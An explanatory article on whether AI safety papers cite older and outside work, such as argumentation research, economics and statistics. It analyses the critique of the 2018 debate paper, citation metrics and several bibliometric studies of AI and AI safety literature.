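# Do AI safety papers now cite older work from economics, control theory, statistics and evolutionary computation?

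## The charge of ignored prior work, and how citations are counted

AI safety research is the study of how to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series of surveys by the group Arb Research, defines the technical side as work meant to keep future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". The survey contains some 800 links, even though this definition excludes policy, law and deliberate misuse by people. It covers several strands of research, including interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally; evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour; and debate, a way to supervise AI systems by having them argue against each other.

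AI safety is a young field, but other fields have already studied many of its problems. Economists have long studied how to get good work out of someone whose effort you cannot observe. Control engineers use feedback to keep machines within safe limits. Statisticians know how to infer a ranking from pairwise comparisons. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed solutions to a problem by mutation and selection, have often seen the process exploit a gap in the stated goal. Critics therefore charge that AI safety researchers rediscover old results and fail to cite the original work. If this is true, researchers are wasting effort and missing existing tools, as well as failing to give credit. The charge may also be out of date, true in 2016, say, but no longer true in 2026.

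*Alignment Gaps*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most specific version of the charge. Its author, who worked for the telecoms company Ericsson, compares four topics in AI alignment (the part of safety research concerned with making a system's goals match what people want) with the academic work that seems relevant to each. The post argues that interpretability papers overlook formal verification, which translates a network into logical formulas and proves things about all its possible inputs. It also argues that papers on aligning AI with human values neglect research on how to combine many people's preferences. On cooperative AI, the author praises a paper on the topic's open problems for covering related work properly, and asks only for more attention to research on fair algorithms.

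The post's author suggests that the gaps exist because some of the older research predates the safety topic and uses different words for the same things. In this account, some researchers do not know of the older work or leave it out on purpose, while others know a little, borrow a point or two and go no further. The author acknowledges that the survey was quick and leans towards formal methods, "especially argumentation", which is also the field behind the post's main example.

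### The debate paper

A human judge may be unable to tell whether a strong AI system's answer to a hard question is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to debate the question. Each system gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the one that said the most true and useful things, and the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

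The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the judge needs to follow only one line of argument instead of the whole tree of possible arguments. The paper proves that, with perfect players, a judge of modest computing power could use the scheme to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

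Researchers on argumentation had been studying games of this general kind since the 1990s. In an argumentative dialogue, software agents make claims from their own knowledge bases. A protocol sets who may move and which replies are allowed. Agents can assert, challenge, question or concede a claim, and a formal criterion determines the outcome, such as which claims all the agents accept at the end. *Alignment Gaps* cites papers from 1997, 2000, 2002, 2003 and 2005, and criticizes the debate paper for not even mentioning about two decades of such work.

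The paper's reference list supports this. None of its 33 entries concerns argumentation dialogues, and the only one on debating as a practice is an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*. Irving and colleagues also write that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates, but they cite nothing on legal argument. Two of the researchers the post recommends, Trevor Bench-Capon and Henry Prakken, are well known for their work on legal argument.

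Still, the reference list reflects reading beyond machine learning. Seven of its 33 entries deal with the psychology of human judgement, most of them with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The acknowledgements thank two people for conversations about belief bias, which may have led to some of those citations, but mention no conversations about argumentation.

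The 2018 paper did omit the older argumentation research, but the post does not show that it duplicated any of it. The post's author identifies no result in the paper that argumentation researchers already had, and says the post will not detail how the older research could solve alignment problems. The closest the author comes is to note that other researchers later restated debate in terms of argumentation theory, in two different ways. That is decent evidence that the two subjects fit together, but weaker evidence that making the connection would have improved the original paper.

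One commenter was glad to learn of argumentation games but thought the post sometimes read like a complaint that a paper on human psychology had not cited one on mice. The commenter agreed that psychologists should know mouse research exists, but said that not every paper needs a paragraph on it, just as a study of deep neural networks can skip the interpretability of decision trees. The commenter was less sure about preferences, because learning what people value is closer to engineering, where the useful citations are to earlier attempts at the same problem.

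The author replied that nobody has to cite everything of general relevance, but that researchers should run a quick keyword search. If they find closely related work, they can mention it so that readers can follow it up, explain why it does not apply, use it, or show what concrete problem it fails to solve.

The mouse comparison seems weak for debate, because both literatures study artificial agents that exchange arguments under fixed rules until one wins. The objection is stronger for formal verification, where safety researchers could reasonably reply that the method answers a different question, though the author would want them to say so in the paper. The author's remedy is a keyword search, but if safety papers miss older work partly because the two literatures use different words, the search will fail in those cases. Searching for "debate" and "argument" would probably have been enough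 for debate, but keywords would work less well for other pairs of fields.

### Older, outside, or used

The charge that a field ignores prior work can include up to three complaints: its papers do not cite old works, they do not cite works from other fields, or they cite such works without using them. A paper can have any one of these faults without the others.

Here, a reference is *older* if it was published at least ten years before the citing paper, and *outside* if it comes from economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation. Two recent papers on debate show that a reference can meet one criterion without the other. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cites older works from 1977, 1991 and 2002, but all three are in theoretical computer science, the field debate theory comes from. The 1991 paper is by Ilan Newman, who also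 co-authored the 2026 one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites an outside work published the same year, by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested players produce a desired result.

The argumentation papers don't fit the charge neatly, because they are older work from within artificial intelligence research, in a different part of the field that focuses more on logic. A study that counted only citations to economics or statistics would have missed their omission, which is the best documented.

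A citation count doesn't show whether a paper uses the work it cites. In the paper by Irving and colleagues, the proof of the main theorem depends on a numbered theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation, while an article on the combinatorics of Go appears only in a footnote, as the source for a remark about very long games. Each counts as one reference. A *token citation*, which names a work without using its ideas, methods or results, also counts as one, and only someone who reads the citing passage can distinguish it from a citation of work the paper uses.

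### One reference list, several measures

Suppose that an AI safety paper from 2026 has the following twenty references.

| Number of works | Field | Year | Reference age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | computer science | 2023 | 3 |
| 1 | computer science (AI safety) | 2016 | 10 |
| 1 | computer science | 1999 | 27 |
| 1 | computer science | 1991 | 35 |
| 1 | economics | 2025 | 1 |
| 1 | economics | 1975 | 51 |
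| 1 | statistics | 2024 | 2 |
| 1 | statistics | 1952 | 74 |

*Reference age* is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited work. The mean age on this list is about 12 years and the median is 3. A few very old works can raise the mean a lot, so a study that reports only the mean may overstate how much a field cites older work.

The *share of older references* is 5 out of 20 (25%), and the share of outside references is 4 out of 20 (20%). Only two works, the 1975 economics article and the 1952 statistics article, are both older and outside (10%). This last figure most closely matches the charge about neighbouring fields, and it can't be calculated from the other two shares. If the paper cites both articles only in a single sentence of its introduction, it has used neither, but the figures are the same.

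A further measure describes how widely a paper's references spread across fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, introduced it for a study of research on language processing, under the name Citation Field Diversity Index. Write *p* for the share of references that go to a given field. The index is one minus the sum of the squares of these shares:

*field diversity index* = 1 − Σ *p*²

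In the invented list, the shares are 0.8 for computer science, 0.1 for economics and 0.1 for statistics, so the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. This means that if you pick a reference at random, put it back and pick again, there is a 34% chance that the two come from different fields. A paper that cites only one field scores 0. The maximum is slightly below 1 and depends on how many fields are counted separately. Wahle and colleagues used 23, so a paper that cited every field equally would score 22/23, or about 0.96.

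The index depends on how accurate the field labels are. Wahle and colleagues took theirs from a program that reads titles and abstracts and is right 86% of the time, and they counted a work once for each field the program gave it. A list of twenty would therefore contain two or three mislabelled works. Moving a single economics article into computer science would cut the index above from 0.34 to about 0.27. Such errors matter less across thousands of papers, and Wahle and colleagues defend the method only for large aggregates.

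The breadth of the labels is a more serious problem for the question about AI safety. Of the four outside fields, only economics has its own label among the 23. Statistics mostly falls under mathematics, control theory under engineering, and evolutionary computation under computer science. Argumentation also falls under computer science, so if the invented paper cited one argumentation paper from 1997, correcting the omission that *Alignment Gaps* criticizes, its index would *fall* from 0.34 to 0.33.

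The 2018 debate paper shows how misleading a good score can be. Sorting its 33 references by hand gives an index between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on whether the two works by the philosopher Nick Bostrom count as philosophy or computer science. Most of that variety comes from psychology. On the narrower definition, the paper has at most one outside reference, an online essay on fairness that could be filed under statistics. It uses Nash equilibria, a staple of economics, throughout without citing Nash, and few readers would call that an oversight. Some ideas are so familiar that authors no longer cite a source for them, which also lowers the count.

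### Why a fixed cutoff year misleads

Comparing papers published over a decade requires the ages of their references, not just the share that date from before a fixed year, such as 2015. That share works for comparing papers from the same year, but over time it will tend to fall even if citation habits don't change, because the cutoff stays fixed. A work from 2014 is two years old when a 2016 paper cites it and twelve years old when a 2026 paper does.

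We can illustrate the size of the effect by imagining papers published in other years whose references are the same ages as the debate paper's 33 references were in 2018.

| Year of the citing paper | Share of references from before 2015 | Share at least ten years old |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 21% |
| 2018 (the actual paper) | 42% | 21% |
| 2022 | 27% | 21% |
| 2026 | 21% | 21% |

These imaginary authors have identical tastes by assumption, yet the pre-2015 share of their citations drops by almost two thirds. A careless reader would conclude that researchers were losing interest in older work. A fixed cutoff could also cause the opposite mistake, by hiding a real increase in how much old work authors cite.

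A ten-year threshold that moves with the citing paper avoids this but introduces a subtler distortion. In 2016 AI safety had little ten-year-old literature of its own, so authors who wanted to cite older work generally had to draw on other fields. By 2026 AI safety papers from 2016 also count as old, as one does in the invented list above. The share of older references can therefore rise because safety researchers cite early AI safety papers, even if they cite no more economics or statistics than before. A claim that they now read more widely outside AI safety needs data on both the age and the field of each reference.

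## What citation studies of AI research as a whole found

If AI safety papers cite little older work or work from other fields, they may just resemble other AI papers. Checking this requires knowing how old the references in AI papers usually are and which fields they come from. Several large studies have measured this, mostly for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. None covers safety papers separately, and most of their data end between 2021 and 2024.

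### References have become younger

In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues collected the reference lists of about 71,500 papers published up to 2021 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. The share of older references rose to about 30% in 2014, with one dip around 2000, then fell to a historical low of about 17.5% in 2021.

Reference lists also grew by 42% over those seven years, which accounts for much of the drop. If a 2014 paper had 20 references, six of them older, a comparable 2021 paper would have about 28. Keeping the same six older works and adding only recent ones would have lowered the older share from 30% to 21%. The observed share was 17.5%, or about five older works out of 28. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that NLP authors mostly added new references and dropped relatively few old ones.

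The average age of cited work also varies widely by topic. Singh and colleagues sorted papers by the words in their titles and found that those on word alignment or parsing cited some of the oldest work, while those on question answering or language models cited some of the newest. Much current safety research is about language models, so comparing it with NLP as a whole could make safety authors seem to neglect older work more than other language-model researchers do.

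*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined whether NLP was unusual, using about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022. ArXiv is a server where researchers share papers before or alongside formal publication. The papers covered 15 subject categories, eight of which appear here.

| Category | Mean reference age, 2013 | Mean reference age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
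| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Information theory | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 |

Across the four AI categories, the average age of references fell from above 12 years to below 7. Part of this drop comes from the general AI category, where the mean age fell by more than five years between 2013 and 2014 while the number of submissions halved. This suggests an unusual batch in 2013, perhaps of old papers uploaded late. Without that category, the average still fell from 10.5 years to 6.6. In statistics and the theory of algorithms, references grew older over the same period.

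Nguyen and Eger also report the share of references more than ten years old, but those figures are hard to believe, and their mean reference ages look safer to use. In their mathematics category, the median reference age in 2013 was ten years, so roughly half the references should be older than that, but they report 17%. For NLP in 2021 they report less than 4%, while Singh and colleagues found 17.5% with the same threshold.

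The widest survey is *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 1% of the papers from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of about 240 million papers. It found that the share of older references in NLP has fallen by 12.8% from its 2015 peak and in machine learning by 5.5%, compared with 2.2% for the average field since 2019. The share also fell in linguistics, by 4.6%, and in mathematics, by 2.8%.

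These relative declines are much smaller than the one in the ACL Anthology, which was down about 42% from its 2014 level. Most of the difference probably comes from which papers the two corpora include. The Anthology holds papers from specialist NLP venues, whereas OpenAlex applies its field labels very loosely. It labels 14.5 million papers as AI, more than it labels as geology, and a corpus that broad will include many papers by people who work far from the fast-moving centre of the field.

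### Neglect or growth?

Researchers in this debate agree that AI papers now cite younger work than they did in 2014, but they disagree about what to conclude about the papers' authors. Singh and colleagues attribute the change largely to the rapid growth in the number of papers and to the switch to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. But they also ask whether researchers have gone too far and are ignoring important older work. Nguyen and Eger object to calling the change a bias because, in their view, old knowledge goes out of date quickly in a field that produces new knowledge quickly.

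Growth can lower the age of references even if nothing goes out of date. If authors picked their references at random from everything their field had published, half of their references would be at least ten years old in a field whose yearly output doubles every ten years. If output doubled every four years, only 18% would be that old. According to Nguyen and Eger, submissions to the main ACL conference, a leading NLP venue, rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, doubling about every four years. At that rate, an author with no preference for new work would cite about as little older work as Singh and colleagues observed in 2021. The match is partly luck, since real authors don't choose at random and NLP did not always grow this fast, but it shows that a low share of older references is weak evidence of neglect.

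However, if a field keeps doubling every four years, the mix of old and new papers in its literature stays the same, and so does the age of randomly chosen references. Growth makes references younger only while it is speeding up and for some years afterwards, as the literature adjusts. Their age should then level off, and may already have done so. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the mean reference age in NLP was 6.3 years in 2020, 6.1 in 2021 and 6.2 in 2022, and they expect the decline to stop soon.

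Their evidence that growth is the cause comes from comparing the 15 categories. The AI categories had the fastest growth in submissions and the steepest fall in reference age, while the established fields had neither. This is suggestive, but the four AI categories also went through the deep learning revolution together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more papers from the effect of new methods. Some of the growth may also reflect researchers starting to post on arXiv, as Nguyen and Eger acknowledge for economics.

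In their 2024 paper, Wahle and colleagues tried to control for growth by dividing each year's mean reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers. The adjusted figure for NLP still fell, by 10.4% instead of 12.8%. They concluded that growth does not directly drive the trend.

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of papers doesn't control for the field's growth. When the number of papers rises, the division makes any decline in age steeper, so the adjusted figure should fall faster than the raw one. It fell more slowly, which may be because the two figures peaked in different years or because OpenAlex has fewer papers for the most recent years. Neither explanation would show whether growth caused the decline. The adjustment also uses the field's size, but the relevant quantity is its growth rate.

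Another result in the same paper is better evidence that growth is not the whole explanation. In computer science, a larger number of papers went with a higher mean reference age from 2000 to 2010 (a correlation of 0.62), but with a lower one from 2010 to 2020 (−0.54). Something other than growth must have pushed references towards older work in the first decade. Singh and colleagues point to a 2014 study by Alex Verstak and colleagues, who found that 28% of the references in computer science papers published in 2013 were to work more than ten years old, a share 39% higher than in 1990. Verstak and colleagues attributed the increase to online archives and search engines, which made old papers easier to find.

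Faster growth probably accounts for a good part of the decline since 2014, but no study has shown how much. The growth coincided with deep learning, which gave researchers a good reason to stop citing many earlier methods. To separate their effects, a study would need a subfield that grew quickly without changing its methods, or one that changed its methods without growing.

If a paper omits a useful result from 1995, readers lose out whether the author was careless or had too much to read. The reason for the omission matters more for assigning blame and choosing a fair comparison. A young, fast-growing field will tend to cite recent work whatever its researchers' habits, so safety papers should be compared with other fast-growing parts of AI rather than with mathematics.

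The older references that remain also seem to matter less to the papers that cite them. Nguyen and Eger used labels from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that flags a reference as highly influential based mainly on how often the citing paper mentions it. Flagged references were on average 0.8 years younger than references in general. This small gap suggests that passing mentions are somewhat more common among older works.

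### Which fields AI papers cite

NLP papers cite older work when they cite outside computer science. In the 2024 data from Wahle and colleagues, most of the computer science that NLP papers cite is four to ten years old, while work from other fields is more often ten to twenty years old. Replacing a psychology reference with a computer science one will therefore usually lower the mean age of a paper's references.

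*We are Who We Cite*, a 2023 study by Wahle and colleagues of about 77,000 NLP papers and 3.1 million references, found that the share of references going to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. As an illustration, if computer science references were always 7 years old and all others 15, this shift alone would cut the mean age from 10.7 years to 8.4. Other factors must also have affected the age of references, since they grew older until 2014 even as the computer science share rose.

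Over the whole period, 7.6% of NLP's references went to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology. NLP directs a larger share of its references to computer science than any of the 23 fields in the study does, including computer science itself.

The study's main finding is that NLP's field diversity index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The decline is clear, but the paper is inconsistent about how low the index fell. The abstract gives these figures for NLP's engagement with other fields, whereas the main text gives 0.31 for *incoming* citations, those that NLP papers receive. For the references that NLP papers make, the main text reports a fall of about 0.18, or 30%, between 1980 and 2020, which would leave the index at about 0.42. But if 83% of references go to computer science, the index can't be higher than about 0.31, however evenly the rest are spread. The computer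 science share is easier to trust than the index. Between 1980 and 2020, the average field's index rose by 0.08.

Another measure is the share of references in NLP papers that go to other NLP papers. It rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020, which only brought NLP level with the average field in 2022. In 1980 NLP had a small literature of its own, so it had to cite other fields. AI safety was in the same position more recently.

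AI research as a whole seems to have turned towards computer science before deep learning. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used Microsoft's index of academic papers to trace citations back to the 1950s. They found that early AI researchers tended strongly to cite philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly.

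### Two newer studies that seem to disagree

The most recent work does not show a change in how much AI papers cite other disciplines, although the findings of two 2026 papers appear to conflict. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's reliance on outside disciplines has grown, while *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes research communities that mostly keep to themselves.

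Li and colleagues analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP, and web search and information retrieval. They used Shannon entropy to measure how widely each paper's references spread across disciplines. Entropy is zero if all references come from one discipline and rises as they spread more evenly. It averaged about 1.9 for machine learning and about 1.5 for the other subfields, and Li and colleagues report that it "remains largely unchanged over time". It should have risen if reliance on outside disciplines had grown.

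The claim of growing openness seems to rest on citations between the five AI subfields. Li and colleagues divided the number of citations from one subfield to another by the number expected if citations were random and proportional to how many papers each subfield publishes, so a ratio of 1 matches chance. The ratio for general AI papers citing one another fell from 2.0 to 0.4, and Li and colleagues interpret such declines as a sign of openness. In computer vision, however, the same ratio rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The clearest change between subfields was that vision and NLP papers cited machine learning more, with ratios rising from 0.8 to 1.3 and from 0.6 to 1.1. These citations are still within AI, so they don't show that AI papers cite outside fields such as economics more.

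Muntakim and colleagues studied 32,559 papers published between 2015 and 2024 in NLP, computer vision and machine learning. The machine learning papers all came from one conference, NeurIPS. The study connected the papers with 573,126 links of six types, such as one paper extending another or addressing a limitation stated in it. Links from any one field to another were less common than expected by chance.

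Many of the links, however, are not citations. Two of the six types connect papers with very similar abstracts and publication dates the right distance apart. The other four start from a sentence in a paper, such as an admitted limitation, and extend to other papers on related subjects. Papers from the same field often use the same vocabulary, so this method will find links within fields more easily than links between them.

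The study therefore checked the pattern against 138,049 real citations. Between 2022 and 2024, papers in each field cited their own field about twice as often as chance predicts. NLP and vision papers rarely cited each other, at 0.06 and 0.11 times the rate predicted by chance. Vision papers cited machine learning slightly more than chance predicts, at 1.12 times the rate, so all six cross-field flows fall below chance in the constructed links but not in the real citations. Li and colleagues found a similar ratio of 1.1 for vision papers citing machine learning over their whole period.

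Citing other subfields less often than expected by chance is not much of a failing, because the baseline assumes that a researcher working on translation is as likely to need a given paper on image recognition as one on translation. Muntakim and colleagues also counted only citations between papers in their corpus, so citations to economists would not have changed any of these numbers.

Two findings still conflict: the 2023 study by Wahle and colleagues found that citation diversity fell in NLP, while Li and colleagues found no change in any of five subfields. The periods covered could matter, since one study starts in 1980 and the other in 2000, when the move towards computer science was already well under way. The method of averaging could matter even more. Wahle and colleagues define their index over all of a field's citations together, whereas Li and colleagues score each paper separately.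 If half of a field's papers cite only linguistics and the other half only computer science, each paper scores zero but the field as a whole scores 0.5. If the papers citing linguistics then stop appearing, the field's score drops to zero while the average paper's score stays the same. Something like this may have happened in NLP, where linguistics' share of references outside computer science fell from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020.

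Unreliable field labels are another problem. Li and colleagues report that 30% of machine learning's citations come from statistical disciplines, and that 20% of the literature cited in general AI and machine learning comes from engineering disciplines such as control and systems engineering. These figures are poor evidence that AI researchers draw heavily on statistics or control theory, because a good deal of ordinary AI research is probably labeled as belonging to other disciplines. A paper on Bayesian neural networks, for example, could easily count as statistics even if its author has never published outside AI. Under the same labels, computer vision draws on aerospace engineering, and web search relies mostly on computational mechanics, which deals with things like stress in materials.

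### Papers funded by industry

Companies fund or carry out much of AI research, and they might be less inclined to cite older work. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, using about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Most of their analysis covers the last five years of that period.

Industry-funded papers cited slightly newer work. Their references had a mean age of 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 5.03 for papers with no declared funding, so the largest gap was about three months. Industry-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups.

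The paper's full title also includes "greater insularity", but the evidence for that is even weaker. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers two percentage points more than average, but the other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more strongly. Industry-funded papers were therefore the least insular of the three on this measure.

Gnewuch and colleagues identified funding from the acknowledgements, so they may have put some papers in the wrong group. Company employees often acknowledge no funder, because the company pays their salaries, and their papers would then count as unfunded. If many company papers are in the unfunded group, the real difference between industry and academia could be larger than three months. This limits what we can learn from the study about AI safety, where company laboratories write many of the papers.

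### Which baseline to use

The studies give quite different answers to the simple question of how old an AI paper's references are.

| Study | Papers counted | Years | Mean reference age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | NLP, ACL Anthology | 1965–2021 | 6.0 |
| Nguyen and Eger | NLP, arXiv | 2022 only | 6.2 |
| Nguyen and Eger | Machine learning, arXiv | 2022 only | 7.6 |
| Wahle and colleagues (2024) | NLP, OpenAlex | 1980–2023 | 9.4 |
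| Wahle and colleagues (2024) | Machine learning, OpenAlex | 1980–2023 | 9.6 |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Ten AI conferences | 2018–2022 | 4.8 to 5.0 |

A safety paper whose references average seven years old would be citing older work than the conference papers do, but newer work than the OpenAlex sample does. The arXiv figures are probably the fairest comparison for most safety papers, which also tend to appear on arXiv first. Those figures also cover a single recent year, 2022, but that was four years ago, so they leave out everyone who has started writing about AI since ChatGPT came out that November.

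## What studies of the AI safety literature have measured

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how old the references in AI safety papers are, or what share of them go to economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation. Researchers have done several quantitative studies of the safety literature, some with citation data available, but they counted things such as topics, co-authors and the citations that safety papers receive.

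These studies are still useful here because each had to decide which papers count as AI safety, and that decision can affect how much outside work the selected papers appear to cite.

### Filters that remove outside work

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps a map of science that groups publications into clusters by their citations to each other. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used the map to list 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were AI papers. After reading titles and then a sample of abstracts, they kept eight, with 15,197 papers in total. Three were about robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), two about interpretability and three about reward learning, in which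 a system infers what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective.

Although the clusters come from citations, the 50% rule makes them a poor measure of how much safety papers draw on other fields. A safety paper that mostly cites control theory would probably land in a cluster of control theory papers, and that cluster would fail the rule, so the method is biased towards papers that cite AI.

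Toner and Acharya also name the most-cited works in each area. Those for robustness and interpretability date from 2014 and 2015. Those for reward learning are a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2004 and 2000, on inverse reinforcement learning, which works out an agent's goal from its behaviour. All three were more than ten years old when the brief came out, so researchers in at least one part of AI safety still cite older work. But all three are about AI or robotics, and the ranking covers only works inside the clusters, so an economics article would almost certainly not have appeared on it, however many papers in the clusters cited it.

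The brief also describes a ninth cluster that did not meet the search criteria. It contains 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, and one of its four most-cited works is *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Toner and Acharya think many papers cite the book only to mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract thought is easier for computers than seeing or walking, so many of these older references may be token citations.

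In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took a different approach, searching two databases of journal and conference papers in November 2023 for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found through 11 influential works, then read the 2,783 candidates and kept 383. They mapped the words in the titles and abstracts and found four groups, one of them about controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. They write that this group "directly mirrors the principles of control theory and systems engineering".

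The resemblance is not evidence that safety papers cite control theory, because the abstracts would look the same if safety researchers were working on control engineers' problems without citing them. The review recorded how often other works cited each paper, but not what each paper cited.

The review also excluded papers about a single application. The same two researchers give safe AI for electrical grids as an example in a later paper. Engineers who work on grids are among the people most likely to cite control theory, so this rule probably makes safety research look more cut off from control theory than it is. The rule is reasonable for a review of general methods, but anyone reusing the corpus to study references should put those papers back, or at least check how much they change the results.

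The later paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), expanded the corpus to 1,780 safety papers and compared them with 1,770 papers on AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and unfairness. It warns that when two communities work side by side without engaging, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them. Its data can't show whether this happens, because they consist of titles and abstracts.

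About 78% of the expanded safety corpus came from 35 selected laboratories and other individual authors, so a count of its references would mostly reflect the habits of established groups. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, instead analysed 608 documents that contain "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They report that the field relies mainly on computer science, engineering and mathematics, but this describes the subject categories of the documents, not the works they cite. A search for those two phrases will also miss papers that study the same problems in another field's vocabulary.

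### Why two studies counted co-authors

In two recent studies, researchers considered using citations but chose to measure co-authorship instead. The larger study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by Roytburg and Miller (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1% of co-author links were within safety or within ethics.

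The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figure for either group. Of the links involving safety authors, 73.5% stayed within safety, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. These figures are consistent if the overall one excludes authors who have worked on both subjects. For every link between safety and ethics, there would then be 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.92 out of 5.92 links, or 83.1%, would stay within one group. The same arithmetic reproduces the overall figure of 71.2% that Roytburg and Miller report for a second network, which links papers that share authors.

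The abstract's figure of "over 80% of collaborations" therefore seems to describe only the specialists, while authors with a mixed record make up 51% of the network. The specialists do separate into groups, since random pairing would keep only about half of their links inside a group, but the figure makes the whole field sound more divided than it is.

Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations because they think it most directly shows collaboration and full engagement with another researcher's agenda. They also note that AI research, with 3.2 authors per paper, is collaborative enough to produce a dense network. Citations are noisy, run in one direction and only imperfectly show how readers received a work. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their result measures social and institutional separation, and that each group may still pick up ideas by reading the other's work.

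Co-authorship is a sensible measure for the study's purpose, but it is close to useless for finding out whether safety papers draw on older outside work, because it can't capture the use of work by researchers who have died. The study also looked at links with ethics, which is not one of the four outside fields, so it would have left out economics and control theory even if it had counted citations.

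The second study is *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post by social science PhD students at Columbia University. They hand-picked 200 papers published from 2015 to 2025, starting with landmark works and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belonged to a single connected network. Universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower in centrality, which the students took as a sign that these companies' research is more insular.

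A commenter suggested adding citations, and pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite a single paper on the list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The students replied that they had seriously considered it but could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They added that a citation is more ambiguous than a shared byline, and that they were more interested in collaboration than in influence.

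The problem with age applies to counts of the citations a paper receives, since a 2016 paper has had ten years to collect them and a 2026 paper only months. Counting the references a paper makes avoids this problem, because a reference list doesn't grow after publication. The students' second objection, that a reference can be praise, criticism or padding, applies to both counts.

The corpus of 200 papers chosen from reading lists would suit a small study of references well. Commenters complained that it represents the field's canon and not its ordinary output. But newcomers learn from the canon, so an older economics paper's absence from all 200 reference lists would matter more than its absence from the reference lists of 200 random papers.

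### Borrowed ideas and research culture

Reading papers closely can reveal borrowing that doesn't show up in their reference lists. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback. They kept the 94 that treat human values as a central concern, and two readers answered a set of questions about each. They report that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. They also report that 87% use utility maximization, the assumption from economics that an agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected payoff, and that papers often leave this commitment to an economic outlook unstated.

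If that is right, many alignment papers use economic ideas without saying where they come from, as the debate paper used Nash equilibria without citing Nash. But the 87% figure is partly a result of how the sample was drawn. The usual method in this literature, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to maximize a score learned from people's comparisons. Smart and colleagues say the figure is not surprising. It is also debatable whether such papers should cite economists, since nearly all of machine learning maximizes some numerical objective.

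The other figure has a different weakness, which is that the readers' agreement on whether a paper defines values was not much better than chance. They agreed 75% of the time, while two people who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree on 67% of papers. Neither figure counts references to economics, so the study doesn't distinguish papers that ignore the economic literature from papers that cite it in passing.

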